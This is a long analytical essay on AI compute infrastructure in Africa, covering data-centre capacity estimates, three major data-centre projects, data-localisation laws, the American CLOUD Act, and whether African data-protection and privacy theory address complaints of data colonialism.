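Anyone may download the WAXAL speech recordings, but training a model on them takes computers that few African universities or start-ups have. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the data centres that house them. Most of it is outside Africa, though companies have announced billions of dollars of projects to build more on the continent. These projects should help if the main problem is where the machines are, but if the problem is who controls them, an American-owned data centre in Cape Town may leave Africans with much the same complaint.

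### Where the chips are

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where a cloud company's customers can store data and run programs. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of the largest cloud companies' regions and sorted countries by the AI compute available there. "Compute North" countries had compute suited to training AI models, "Compute South" countries had compute better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries had none. The census shows what customers can rent in each country, but not the number of chips. It also leaves out chips that companies, universities and governments keep for their own use.

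The more recent *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of AI computing capacity from an inventory of 9,946 data centres compiled from public documents. Only 181 had direct evidence of AI use, so the researchers used them to train a program that recognises AI facilities by features such as power density and cooling. By this estimate, the United States held 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts (GW) of AI-oriented capacity identified for 2024, or 67%. Announced plans would raise its share to 73% by 2030, when the ten largest national markets would hold 93%. All other countries, almost certainly including every African one, would share about 3.4 GW.

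The method covers only facilities that leave a public record. It puts China at 2.5 GW even in 2030, which looks low for a country with such a large AI industry, so its estimate of the American share is probably somewhat too high.

Surveys like these can easily miss small African systems. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025) introduced the Africa Compute Tracker in *Take the Train*. It is an interactive map of the continent's AI-capable computers, showing their status as of September 2025. They place southern Africa in the Compute South and most of the continent in the Compute Desert, and report that most African GPUs are several generations old.

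Manouan and colleagues also describe obstacles that more machines would not remove. Cloud companies usually ask for a bank card and charge in dollars. In 2021, 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card, while many more used mobile money, which few cloud companies accept. When the naira falls against the dollar, a Nigerian start-up's computing bill rises in naira even if it uses no more computing.

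### Less than 1% of what?

Africa's share of the world's data centres is a different measure from its share of data-centre capacity, because a data centre may be a few rooms of equipment or a campus that draws as much power as a city. Writers on African AI often treat the two as the same, stating that the continent has less than 1% of one or the other. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) gives both versions and cites the same source for each.

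Some of the figures are wrong. One report gives Africa 223 of the world's 11,800 data centres and calls this "less than 0.02 percent". The fraction is 0.019, or 1.9%. The report apparently presents the fraction as a percentage, which understates Africa's share about a hundredfold.

| What is counted | Figure for Africa | Approximate share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 223 to 259 | 2% |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres | no agreed total | 0.6% by one estimate, under 2% by another |
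| GPUs | about 15,000 | 0.2% of AI-oriented capacity |

The 0.6% comes from Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). The higher limit and the number of GPUs come from *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* by Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026). The last share is a rough calculation. Syed and colleagues estimate that 1,024 modern GPUs need 1.6 to 2.4 megawatts (MW), including cooling, so 15,000 would need 23 to 34 MW. That is about 0.2% of the 13.8 GW that Xie and colleagues identified. The calculation mixes sources from different years, and older chips use less power, so the true share could well be lower.

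The common claim is therefore wrong for the number of sites and about right for total capacity, but it overstates Africa's share of AI computing. For comparison, Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, and Saudi Arabia has committed to 18,000 new GPUs through a single national initiative.

Scarcity also raises prices. In May 2026, renting one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa against a global average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Renting eight of them for five days to adapt a speech recogniser to Dholuo would cost about $13,000 at the African price and $7,000 at the global average. Many African developers will therefore choose foreign machines as long as they are allowed to.

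### Who is paying for the new projects

*Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 publicly announced projects in Africa from 2019 to 2025, worth $12.7 billion. Most of the money came from global data-centre operators, the largest cloud companies and development finance institutions (public bodies that invest in poorer countries). The projects are mostly in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt.

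Hung and colleagues call the resulting relationship "asymmetrical interdependence". Capital and physical infrastructure account for 73% of the funding, or about $9.3 billion, but the few global technology firms that dominate the computing layer keep control. A cloud company needs land, electricity and permits to operate in Kenya, and Kenyan customers need its chips and software. But the company can usually build in another country, while Kenya has few other suppliers.

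This description is useful, but announced investment is a poor guide to what exists. A $1 billion project in Kenya that has since stalled would make up 8% of the total by itself. Control also needs to be separated by type of company, because a building's owner, the operator of the computers in it and the chipmaker can each affect a customer in different ways.

### Three projects

The table shows three of the best-known projects as of early December 2026. The power figure for Cassava and the water figures for Cassava and Kenya are estimates scaled up from the model by Syed and colleagues. The estimates are based on evaporative cooling, which removes heat by evaporating water, but the companies may use other methods.

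| | Cassava's "AI factories" | Microsoft and G42 in Kenya | Equinix in Cape Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cassava Technologies, founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire | Microsoft (United States) and G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Equinix (United States) |
| Customers | Governments and businesses that rent GPUs | Kenya's government and East African businesses | Not announced |
| Power | 18–28 MW for 12,000 GPUs | 100 MW at first, up to 1,000 MW | About 174 MW |
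| Water per year | 0.2–0.4 billion litres | 0.6–0.9 billion litres at 100 MW | Up to 4.4 billion litres, by the objectors' estimate |
| Status | Operating in South Africa and Egypt, raising money | Stalled over power and payment guarantees | Approval suspended during an appeal |

Cassava, Strive Masiyiwa's company, buys Nvidia chips, installs them in African data centres and rents them out. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026) dates Cassava's $700 million programme to July 2025. The more recent *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) gives $720 million for 12,000 GPUs in five countries. That is $60,000 per GPU, which presumably includes some of the cost of buildings and networks.

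In Egypt, Cassava and Vodafone began offering GPUs to government bodies and businesses in September (Whitehead, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*, 2026). Cassava's Cape Town site is already full, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Popa in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (2026). The company is talking to American and Middle Eastern investors about raising up to $1 billion, mostly for more chips, but the talks may fail.

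Tsado and Miller warned in a World Economic Forum article that new African data centres could sit empty without affordable GPUs, reliable power and matching demand. A full site is weak evidence against their warning, because one large customer could fill a small site.

Whether Cassava counts as African depends on the test. The insularity measure used for web hosting is based on the location of a company's headquarters, so it would classify Cassava, which is headquartered in London, as foreign. The test in the Esethu licence for isiXhosa recordings is also based on shareholding, and would probably classify Cassava as African. Cassava also depends on a single American supplier, Nvidia, for its chips, and since October it has hosted Nvidia's Nemotron models for customers, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI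 adoption*.

Making the chips does not by itself let Nvidia read the data of Cassava's customers, but a supplier or its government can stop future deliveries. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including nearly all those in Africa, could buy. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

President William Ruto announced Microsoft and G42's Kenyan data centre project in Washington in May 2024. It was to run on geothermal power from Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and host an East African region for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. By May 2026 it was unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), and Ruto blamed a lack of power.

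The full project would need 1,000 MW, which is about a third of Kenya's installed capacity (3,000 to 3,200 MW) or 41% of its record peak demand (2,444 MW), according to figures from Tom's Hardware. An official at Kenya's investment agency exaggerated in saying that it would use more than half of the country's power. The first phase of 100 MW would have added only about 4% to the peak. The demand for power was a good reason to refuse the full project, but it does not by itself explain why the first phase stalled.

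The two companies wanted Kenya's government to promise yearly payments for a set amount of computing capacity, and the talks broke down when it could not guarantee as much as they wanted, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Under such a contract, Kenya would have paid even if its ministries had left the machines idle, so taxpayers would have carried much of the risk of a data centre that two foreign companies owned. Investors often ask for similar guarantees for power stations in countries where demand is uncertain, and the request suggests that Microsoft was not confident of filling the site.

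A senior official at Kenya's information ministry said the project was "not failed or withdrawn", according to ARY News' *Microsoft's African data center falters on payment demands*. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) still described it as the company's most stalled African project. A Greek energy company has proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, according to Whitehead's *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (2026). This would avoid the shortage, but Kenya's grid is unusually clean, so an off-grid site that burned gas would cause much higher emissions.

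On 14 July 2026 Cape Town's planning tribunal voted four to one to rezone land near the airport, clearing the way for Equinix to build two data centres with more than 120,000 square metres of floor space. The application did not mention how much water or power they would need. Kretzmann (2026), in *Giant data centres get the first green light from Cape Town tribunal*, reports that the majority expected a later site plan to deal with this. The dissenting member, Wally Johnstone, said that most of the tribunal did not know what the site would require.

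The objectors are the Housing Assembly, a local social movement, and Foxglove, a British technology-justice organisation. Their lawyer estimated the water use by multiplying 174 MW by 25.5 million litres per megawatt per year:

*174 × 25.5 million = about 4.4 billion litres a year, or 12 million litres a day*

That is a little over 1% of the roughly 900 million litres Cape Town uses each day. The estimate is close to a worst case, because it assumes the site runs at full power all year with traditional cooling. Syed and colleagues calculate that immersion cooling, which submerges the machines in a fluid, would use 98% less water in the United Arab Emirates. A similar saving in Cape Town would cut the total to below 0.1 billion litres a year. The choice of cooling therefore matters more than almost anything else in the application, which supports Johnstone's objection.

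The tribunal's approval is suspended while the appeal continues. An advisory panel heard the case in private on 2 December, and the mayor must decide within 90 days of receiving its recommendation, according to Broughton's *South Africa* (GroundUp, 2026). The objectors' lawyer said that the later site plan could go through without public notice or any right of appeal. The developers have submitted a 91-page reply, and Schutters (2026) found in *Cape Town data centre developers say objectors misunderstand the hustle* that it raised more questions than it answered. *Cape Town tribunal approves land rezoning for two Equinix data centers* (w.media) reported that Equinix has not committed to building and promised to provide details if it does. The city is also drafting rules for large data centres, according to Gakii's *Africa is not your server* (Greenpeace Africa).

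The Cape Town dispute is more about water and power than about data. Equinix mainly rents space, power and network connections to companies that bring their own servers, so nobody outside the company knows whose data the site would hold. The neighbours would face the same demand for water and power whether it served South African banks or American AI developers. They might also get few jobs. Syed and colleagues report that a $300 million American public investment in Africa Data Centres, a Cassava company, created 31.3 MW of capacity and about 100 direct jobs.

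The environmental impact of computing varies a great deal by country. Syed and colleagues' model estimates that running 1,024 GPUs for a year emits 1,964 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Kenya and 9,624 tonnes in the United Arab Emirates. Their list of 16 developing countries with both scarce water and carbon-heavy electricity includes South Africa and Egypt, where Cassava's sites are operating, while the large project in Kenya has stalled.

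### Laws that keep data in the country

Some governments use data localisation to bring data home without waiting for foreign investors. African laws differ in how far they go:

- **Nigeria.** Guidelines from 2013 require government data to stay on servers in the country unless officials approve an exception.
- **Rwanda.** The 2021 data-protection law requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the regulator has certified them to keep it elsewhere.
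- **Zambia.** The Data Protection Act of 2021 requires them to process and store personal data in the country. The minister can exempt some kinds of data, but not sensitive data such as health records.
- **Kenya.** The 2019 act lets the government require local processing for strategic reasons. Regulations require at least one copy of certain records, such as those for elections and civil registration, to be in Kenya.

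Many other African countries, including South Africa, mainly set conditions for sending personal data abroad and do not require local storage. Under Zambia's act, researchers who repeated the Lusaka ultrasound study would have to use a server in Zambia to store any scans that identified the women.

The best argument for localisation is that regulators and courts can act more easily on machines in their own country. Kenya's regulator, for example, could hardly search foreign servers for copies of the iris scans. Local storage also protects public services from foreign sanctions and cut undersea cables, and can make them faster. Manouan and colleagues cite a study in which requests from Africa to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud regions typically took 74 to 84 milliseconds round trip, compared with 12 to 15 milliseconds in Europe and North America. Localisation may also persuade companies to build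 local data centres by guaranteeing them a market.

Localisation has drawbacks, especially for small countries. Rwanda has three data centres, so its businesses have little choice of supplier. A power failure at one could disable a large part of the country's services if there were no copy abroad. Rwanda can generate only about 406 MW of electricity, and a single 100 MW AI facility would need a quarter of that. Localisation also makes it harder to pool data. Researchers building a speech recogniser for Hausa would want recordings from Nigeria and Niger, but could not easily train on them together if each country required its recordings to stay within its borders. For this reason, Manouan and colleagues count strict data-sovereignty laws among the barriers to African AI.

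A more serious risk of local storage is surveillance. If police want a journalist's messages from a server in Ireland, they usually need the company's cooperation or a formal request to the Irish authorities, who can refuse. If the server is in their own country, they can threaten the company's local staff or seize the machine. Data-protection laws often exempt national security, so a law that requires local storage may not protect the data from the state. Localisation is much safer in Kenya, where judges have repeatedly ruled against the government, than in a country where judges rarely do. Zimbabwe's government wanted a national face database, and storing the images locally would have kept them from a Chinese company but not from the Zimbabwean police.

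### Orders from a foreign court

Local storage does not always keep data from foreign governments either. The American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 ended a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

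Suppose a Johannesburg clinic keeps its records in Microsoft's South African cloud region. An American prosecutor who wanted a patient's file for a fraud case could get a warrant and serve it on Microsoft in the United States. Microsoft might then have to copy the file from South Africa, even if neither the clinic nor a South African judge had agreed. Storing the records in Johannesburg instead of Virginia would make the clinic's service faster but would not remove this power.

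The act allows less than critics sometimes claim. Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant, based on evidence of a crime, to obtain the contents of someone's files, and the act does not let American officials browse foreign servers. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia signed the first of these agreements. For customers in countries without one, providers have to rely on older, weaker arguments about respect for foreign law.

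The act's reach depends on who runs the computers rather than who owns the building. Equinix normally has no access to the data on its customers' servers, so an order to it would probably produce nothing, while an American cloud company renting space in the same building could have to comply. An American court might have no power over a South African operator such as Stratos Lab unless the company also did enough business in the United States. Stratos Lab is installing more than 400 Nvidia GPUs with local partners (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). Cassava's London headquarters could expose it to similar orders from British authorities.

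If a ministry encrypts its archive and keeps the only key, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled files. Encryption works less well for AI, because chips normally have to process the data unscrambled.

### What local siting changes

None of the three projects has led to a known breach of anyone's data rights, and none collects data from Africans in the way that Meta or Tools for Humanity did. They matter to the argument about data colonialism because data like that in the earlier cases has to be stored and processed somewhere. Putting the machines in Africa makes services faster, gives regulators something to inspect and brings in some tax and a few jobs, but it does not determine who profits from a model. An American company that trained a speech recogniser in Cape Town on the open Setswana recordings would own the result, just as it would in Virginia. A Kenyan university that rented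 GPUs in Frankfurt under a sensible contract would also own its model, and would probably pay less for the training.

The university would still depend on a supplier that could raise prices or close the university's account. Local ownership reduces that risk, and so does having several suppliers, which may be easier to achieve. Hung and colleagues conclude that infrastructure in a country is necessary but not sufficient for real power over AI.

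Local siting gives African governments and residents more power to refuse than they had in most of the earlier cases. A company can copy a genome or a speech dataset without asking anyone nearby, but a data centre needs land, electricity and usually water, so somebody local can object to it. Kenya did not accept the guarantees that Microsoft and G42 wanted, and a housing movement in Cape Town has held up a multinational's plans for months. Refusing has a drawback, since Kenya still has no Azure region and its businesses use machines elsewhere. The terms of the next project will depend partly on whether officials insist on seeing its water and power figures and knowing who its customers are before they approve it.

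## What privacy and data-protection law catch in these cases

The objectors in Cape Town relied on planning law, because data-protection law does not deal with water or electricity. Several of the other disputes went to data-protection regulators or to courts that applied privacy rights. If privacy can account for everything that went wrong in those disputes, critics have little need for a separate idea of data colonialism. One way to find out is to ask which complaints would remain if everyone had followed every data-protection rule.

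### What counts as an injury to privacy

Many writers define privacy as control. Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, called it "the control we have over information about ourselves", a definition quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. On this view, a person is injured when information about them goes somewhere without their permission, even if nothing bad follows. Worldcoin's agents accepted the terms for some Kenyans, who lost control in this sense. But a woman who knowingly records her Dholuo for an open dataset has exercised control, so under this definition she has no complaint, however much a company later earns from the recording.

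Contextual integrity, the theory set out in Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, such as health care or education. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each norm by five items: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared. When a patient in Lusaka tells her midwife that she has HIV, the condition is confidentiality. If the clinic tells her employer, the recipient has changed and the flow breaks the norm, even if she signed a form allowing it.

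In Nissenbaum's view, the usual system of notice and consent can allow any practice, as long as people are told about it and can refuse. Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) argues that clearer privacy policies would not solve this, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree.

Contextual integrity therefore covers more than a consent rule does. Using DNA from a study of human history to plan a commercial chip changes the purpose of the data flow, so it could wrong the Nama donors even if contracts between universities allowed it. The theory is harder to apply where people have no settled norms yet, as with training AI on ultrasound scans. Nissenbaum acknowledges that many of the examples come from contemporary American life. The theory is also hard to apply to raw signals such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, which mean nothing on their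 own and so fall outside the norms. Trackers on African websites collect a great deal of this data.

Citron and Solove (2022), two American law professors, start instead from the damage and list seven kinds of privacy harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship. They wanted to help American courts, which often dismiss privacy suits for lack of a recognisable harm and sometimes accept odd substitutes. In a case about iPhone apps that sent out users' data without permission, one court accepted drained batteries and lost storage space as the harm. Citron and Solove would require proof of harm only from people who want compensation. The Worldcoin judgment in Kenya came close to this, because the judge ordered the data deleted without asking whether anyone had lost money, and awarded no damages.

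Much of what happened in the African cases fits the typology of privacy harms. WhatsApp's increasingly insistent pop-up damaged users' autonomy, and a lender who shames a borrower in front of her relatives damages her reputation and her relationships. A missing share of the profits is harder to classify. In The Open University's *Privacy Harms* summary of the typology, an economic harm means losing money or a fall in the value of something you own. A Nigerian whose data earns Meta a few dollars a year has lost no money, and the law does not normally treat the data as her property. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) cautions that the typology grew out of American case law, and that people's own experience of privacy harms is very different.

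It may be a mistake to stretch privacy to cover the missing share. Calo argues in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* that a good definition should have limits, so that we can see when another value, such as equality, is more directly at stake. Calling a complaint about price or bargaining power a privacy complaint makes the actual problem harder to see.

### African data-protection law in 2026

African countries have passed data-protection laws quickly. Coleman counted 17 comprehensive laws in 2017, and Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025) counted 38 in March 2024 in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026) lists 44 laws by April 2026 and 37 countries with a working authority. The *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)*, from the technology-policy consultancy Tech Hive Advisory, puts the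 total at about 45 after Burundi's new law.

Raji and colleagues compared 20 of these laws. All of them require an authority, include criminal penalties and make organisations register with or notify the authority before they process data. Thirteen allow individuals to sue. Only 11 apply to organisations outside the country, so the other nine may not cover a foreign laboratory with no local office.

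Africa's own data-protection treaty is the African Union (AU) Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, or Malabo Convention. The AU adopted it in 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications and took effect only in 2023. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) reports that just 16 of 55 member states had ratified it by October 2025. It attributes this partly to the treaty's combination of data protection with cybersecurity and electronic transactions, which most countries cover in separate laws. Signing does not ensure prompt ratification either, as Benin signed in January 2015 and had still not ratified in July 2024, according to the African Union's official list (2024).

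The African Union's Malabo Convention bars organisations from sending personal data outside the AU unless the destination protects it adequately, as Kimumwe explains for CIPESA, a digital-policy organisation working in eastern and southern Africa. The convention does not require the recipient to return any of the gains from using the data.

The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 comes closer to the critics' concerns. Its aims include fair access to data and fair sharing of the benefits, according to *Comparative analysis of data protection regulations in East African countries*. But the framework is guidance for governments, and a patient or a speaker cannot enforce it. Liberia has been writing a national policy to match it, with help from CIPESA (2025). *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024) found that national agendas often diverge from the AU's strategy, citing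 Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique.

Ferracane and González (2025), in *Data policies in Africa*, found restrictions on data transfers in 46 African economies, up from none before this century. That is slightly more than the number of data-protection laws, probably because some countries put the restrictions in banking or cybersecurity law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa mainly require safeguards at the destination or the person's consent. Togo requires prior authorisation for transfers outside ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, and for large-scale collection of biometric data, according to allAfrica's *Afrique de l'Ouest* (2026). Under a rule like Togo's, Worldcoin would have needed approval before it began scanning people.

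Enforcement has also spread beyond Kenya and Nigeria. In 2023 Angola fined the mobile operator Africell $150,000, and Côte d'Ivoire ordered the ride-hailing app Yango deactivated over suspected recording of conversations in cars. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* for 2026 reports that Angola later fined a technology company $505,000 and that a South African college received an enforcement notice for disclosing its employees' data. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports that Uganda won its first criminal conviction for a data-protection offence in July 2025 and imprisoned a director of a digital lender.

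Most of the known targets of enforcement are operators, lenders, schools and public bodies. Apart from Nigeria's fine on Meta, penalties average less than $1 million, according to Raji and colleagues. Some of the laws allow little more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives South Africa's maximum fine as 10 million rand, and Kenya's as 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover. Kenya's act applies whichever is lower, so its regulator could fine no company more than about $39,000 for a breach. Nigeria's 2023 act sets the maximum at the higher of 10 million naira and 2% of annual gross revenue, which could be a substantial fine for a multinational.

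The authorities also have a lot of paperwork. Senegal's handled 286 declarations and issued 27 authorisations in one quarter, and allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports that requests for authorisation grew between July and September. Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the law committee of Senegal's parliament, called in September for more resources for data-protection authorities across the continent, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Niger's government, by contrast, approved a decree in 2026 that dissolves the country's authority and gives its work to the justice and interior ministries. The interior ministry is also responsible for public security, so it would supervise some of its own uses of data.

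### The charge that these rules are an imposition

Some critics regard the laws themselves as foreign. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, summarise objections to the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Critics say the rules may not suit the social norms, economies or enforcement budgets of poorer countries. *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*, from the South African think tank Cenfri, describes "reflexive replication" by policymakers who fear losing trade and investment. Erforth, in a working paper on digital cooperation, finds that the EU exports its rules to assert itself in a market that American and Chinese companies and governments dominate.

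Mauritius amended its first data-protection law twice to bring it closer to EU law, hoping to attract outsourcing work from Europe, according to *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Tanzania's High Court regularly refers to EU case law when it interprets the national statute. In *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle*, Ambrock approves of the country's gradual progress "towards the European level of data protection" and so assumes that the European level is the goal.

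The charge is strongest for adequacy decisions. According to Smith's *Should African states buy into Europe's data protection rules?*, the EU wants Kenya to be the first of a group of African states to get one, but only if they align their laws with the GDPR. No African country had received one when the law firm Gide reviewed them, though Kenya's talks had entered their final stages by mid-2026. Kenya can accept the terms or go without a decision, much like a WhatsApp user faced with a new privacy policy. The EU can fairly reply that it is protecting its own residents' data, and that the Malabo Convention applies a similar test to countries outside Africa.

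The charge is weaker against the statutes themselves, because African regulators and judges have used them against foreign companies for their own purposes. Nigeria's complaint about unequal terms depended on the similarity between its rules and Europe's. African laws are also diverging from Europe's. Angola's draft revision would make it a crime to scrape personal data without legal authorisation or consent, whatever the purpose. Ghana's 2025 bill would make personal data the property of the person it describes, and treat organisations that hold it as custodians. Ferracane and González add that several African countries have adopted stricter controls on transfers, similar to China's.

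### If everyone had followed the rules

If everyone in the seven cases had obeyed data-protection law, companies would have asked for consent separately for each purpose, carried out proper risk assessments and sent personal data abroad only under lawful conditions.

| Case | What data-protection law catches | What it misses | Other law or rule that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | Trackers that run without consent; unlawful transfers of personal records | Dependence on foreign hosts that could fail or cut off service | None so far, though public contracts could require a backup |
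| Meta in Nigeria | Forced consent; unauthorised sharing and transfers | One company's hold over messaging; better terms for Europeans | Competition and consumer law |
| Face images and iris scans | Bundled consent; missing risk assessments; unlawful transfers | The price of a scan; the company's gains from its models; a government that agrees on citizens' behalf | None for price or gains; Kenya's constitutional right to privacy largely overlaps with the statute |
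| Genomes | Use beyond the donors' consent | Donors' lack of income and bargaining power | University contracts and H3Africa's access rules, in part; benefit-sharing treaties exclude human DNA |
| US health agreements | Missing risk assessments; needless sharing of identifiable records | Terms for samples and aggregate data; aid that depends on both | The constitutional duty of public participation, in Kenya |
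| Language recordings | Misuse of speakers' identity details; use of a voice beyond consent | Companies' free use of the recordings; no say for other speakers | Benefit-sharing licences, with no reported payments |
| Data centres | Unlawful use of the personal data inside | Foreign ownership; water and power; payment guarantees | Planning law in Cape Town; contract negotiations in Kenya |

Complying with data-protection law would have made the most difference in the Worldcoin case. If Worldcoin had done a proper assessment and obtained separate consent for AI training, the main remaining complaint would be that $50 was too little. Compliance would also have removed much of the case against Meta. Nigerians would have had roughly the legal protection that Germans have, although Meta could still have offered Germans something better. Compliance would have changed little about the speech datasets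 or the data centres.

The Lusaka ultrasound study comes close to a real example of full compliance, but people can still reasonably disagree about whether Zambia got enough in return. Although other branches of law dealt with some of the remaining complaints in the seven cases, none gave the people the data came from a share of later profits.

The test has limits. Compliance is a long way off in most African countries, and a regulator with a small budget might reasonably deal with abusive lenders before considering how profits are shared. The result also depends on how broadly judges interpret the law. Laws modelled on the GDPR usually require processing to be fair as well as lawful, so a bold judge could hold that taking valuable data without payment is unfair. None of the rulings on these cases went that far.

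### Why these complaints fall outside the law

People consent individually, but what a company learns from their data applies to many others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 traders in a Kano market agree to share their repayment records with a lender. The lender finds that traders who buy phone credit in very small amounts repay less often, and raises its interest rate for everyone who does so. The other 9,000 traders had no say in the rule. Each of them may have rights over the data the lender holds about her, but she cannot withdraw the other traders' records that produced the rule.

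Data-protection law also leaves out data that nobody can trace back to a person, such as a fully anonymised set of tuberculosis scans. Anonymisation means a leak can no longer expose the patients, but they also lose the right to object or to ask where their scans have gone. Kenya's draft National Data Governance Policy proposes a law that would extend regulation to non-personal data, according to Tech Hive Advisory. That law could in principle cover such scans.

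Transfer rules depend on whether data will be as safe abroad as it was at home. Kenyan records on a well-run server in Frankfurt can meet that standard however much the company there earns from them. Data-protection law deals with risks to the individual, and a foreign company's profit is not normally such a risk.

The state usually enforces data-protection law, but in Zimbabwe and in the American health agreements the government was the party offering the data. Statutes generally let public bodies process data for a public task without consent. The regulator is often too close to the government to stop it, as when Kenya's regulator joined the Attorney General in asking for a delay in the health case. Courts can step in, but a Kenyan court has ruled that the regulator cannot decide constitutional claims, so people have to bring them in the High Court, which takes time and money.

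### Wider theories of privacy

Privacy scholars have known about most of these gaps for years, and many have broadened their theories to close them. This is the strongest reply to the claim that critics need a colonial account of the harm.

Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot edited *Group Privacy* (2017), a collection on whether groups can have privacy interests of their own. Floridi has compared most people to sardines. A trawler is after the shoal, so protecting one fish at a time does little good. On this view, the Kano traders who buy small amounts of credit have a shared interest in how the lender classifies them. But the lender's software created this group, and its members may not know they belong to it, so they have nobody to negotiate for them. The Nama are better placed to negotiate as a group because they already see themselves as a people.

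The American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen makes a more general argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Viljoen distinguishes a person's vertical relation with the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between people whom the data makes comparable. The 1,000 traders have a horizontal relation with the other 9,000, which neither stronger individual rights nor payment to individuals would properly address. Viljoen proposes that people govern data collectively through democratic institutions, which could prohibit some uses despite individual consent and permit others without it. The idea of horizontal relations fits the Dholuo case well, since the recordings may affect every speaker of the language, not just the few who made them.

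Theories of data justice are more directly about inequality. In *What is data justice?* (2017), Taylor argues that people are entitled to fair treatment in how data makes them visible, whether they can decline to use a technology, and whether data leads to discrimination against them. Being visible on Facebook's population maps was useful to people in Malawi because the maps helped the Red Cross find homes, but nobody could opt out.

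The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, best match the complaints that data-protection law misses. Collective benefit covers what the people who supplied the data received in return, and authority to control covers who set the terms. The principles are not binding. They suit the Nama, a small people with good reason to distrust outside researchers, much better than Dholuo speakers, who have no single body that could exercise authority over recordings of their language. A government that claimed this authority for a whole nation might use it against its own minorities.

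African writers have drawn similar conclusions from communal ethics. Ugar, in *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction*, argues that principles of privacy, autonomy and human rights still let companies treat people as commodities, and put the burden on the people the data describes, who rarely control how companies extract it. Ugar would give companies duties of care, beneficence and respect for dignity, based on Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become persons through their relations with others. Barrett and colleagues recommend communal arrangements such as data trusts and call for challenging unequal power within African societies.

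Ugar is right that the burden should move to the companies, but a duty of beneficence is risky if the company decides what is good for people. Worldcoin spoke of building the infrastructure for a universal basic income, and Facebook could present Free Basics as an act of care. Some outside body would have to judge such claims.

African human-rights law could offer a basis for a collective claim over data. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives rights to peoples as well as individuals, including the right to development and the right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources. Draft African guidelines link data access to the rights to information and development, according to the press-freedom organisation MISA (2026). No court appears to have treated data as part of a people's wealth under the Charter.

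### Whether the wider theories replace the colonial account

Even when a project complies fully with data-protection law, critics can use these theories to describe most of what may still be wrong with it, without calling it colonial. Viljoen's theory explains why all Dholuo speakers should have a say, and it would apply equally to the volunteers in Chapel Hill. The CARE principles explain why the Nama should benefit.

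But scholars did this by moving far from the ordinary meaning of privacy. A claim to vote on how a speech recogniser is used, or to share in its income, is about government and property. Coleman had already argued that data-protection law would fail without competition law, and Birhane had already objected to outsiders' control over knowledge about Africans. Scholars who hold the wider theories therefore accept the critics' main point, that people can have a serious complaint which individual privacy rights do not cover. Regulators now argue in these terms too. In November 2026 the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission urged African countries to take control of their data to protect their digital sovereignty, according to Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty* (2026).

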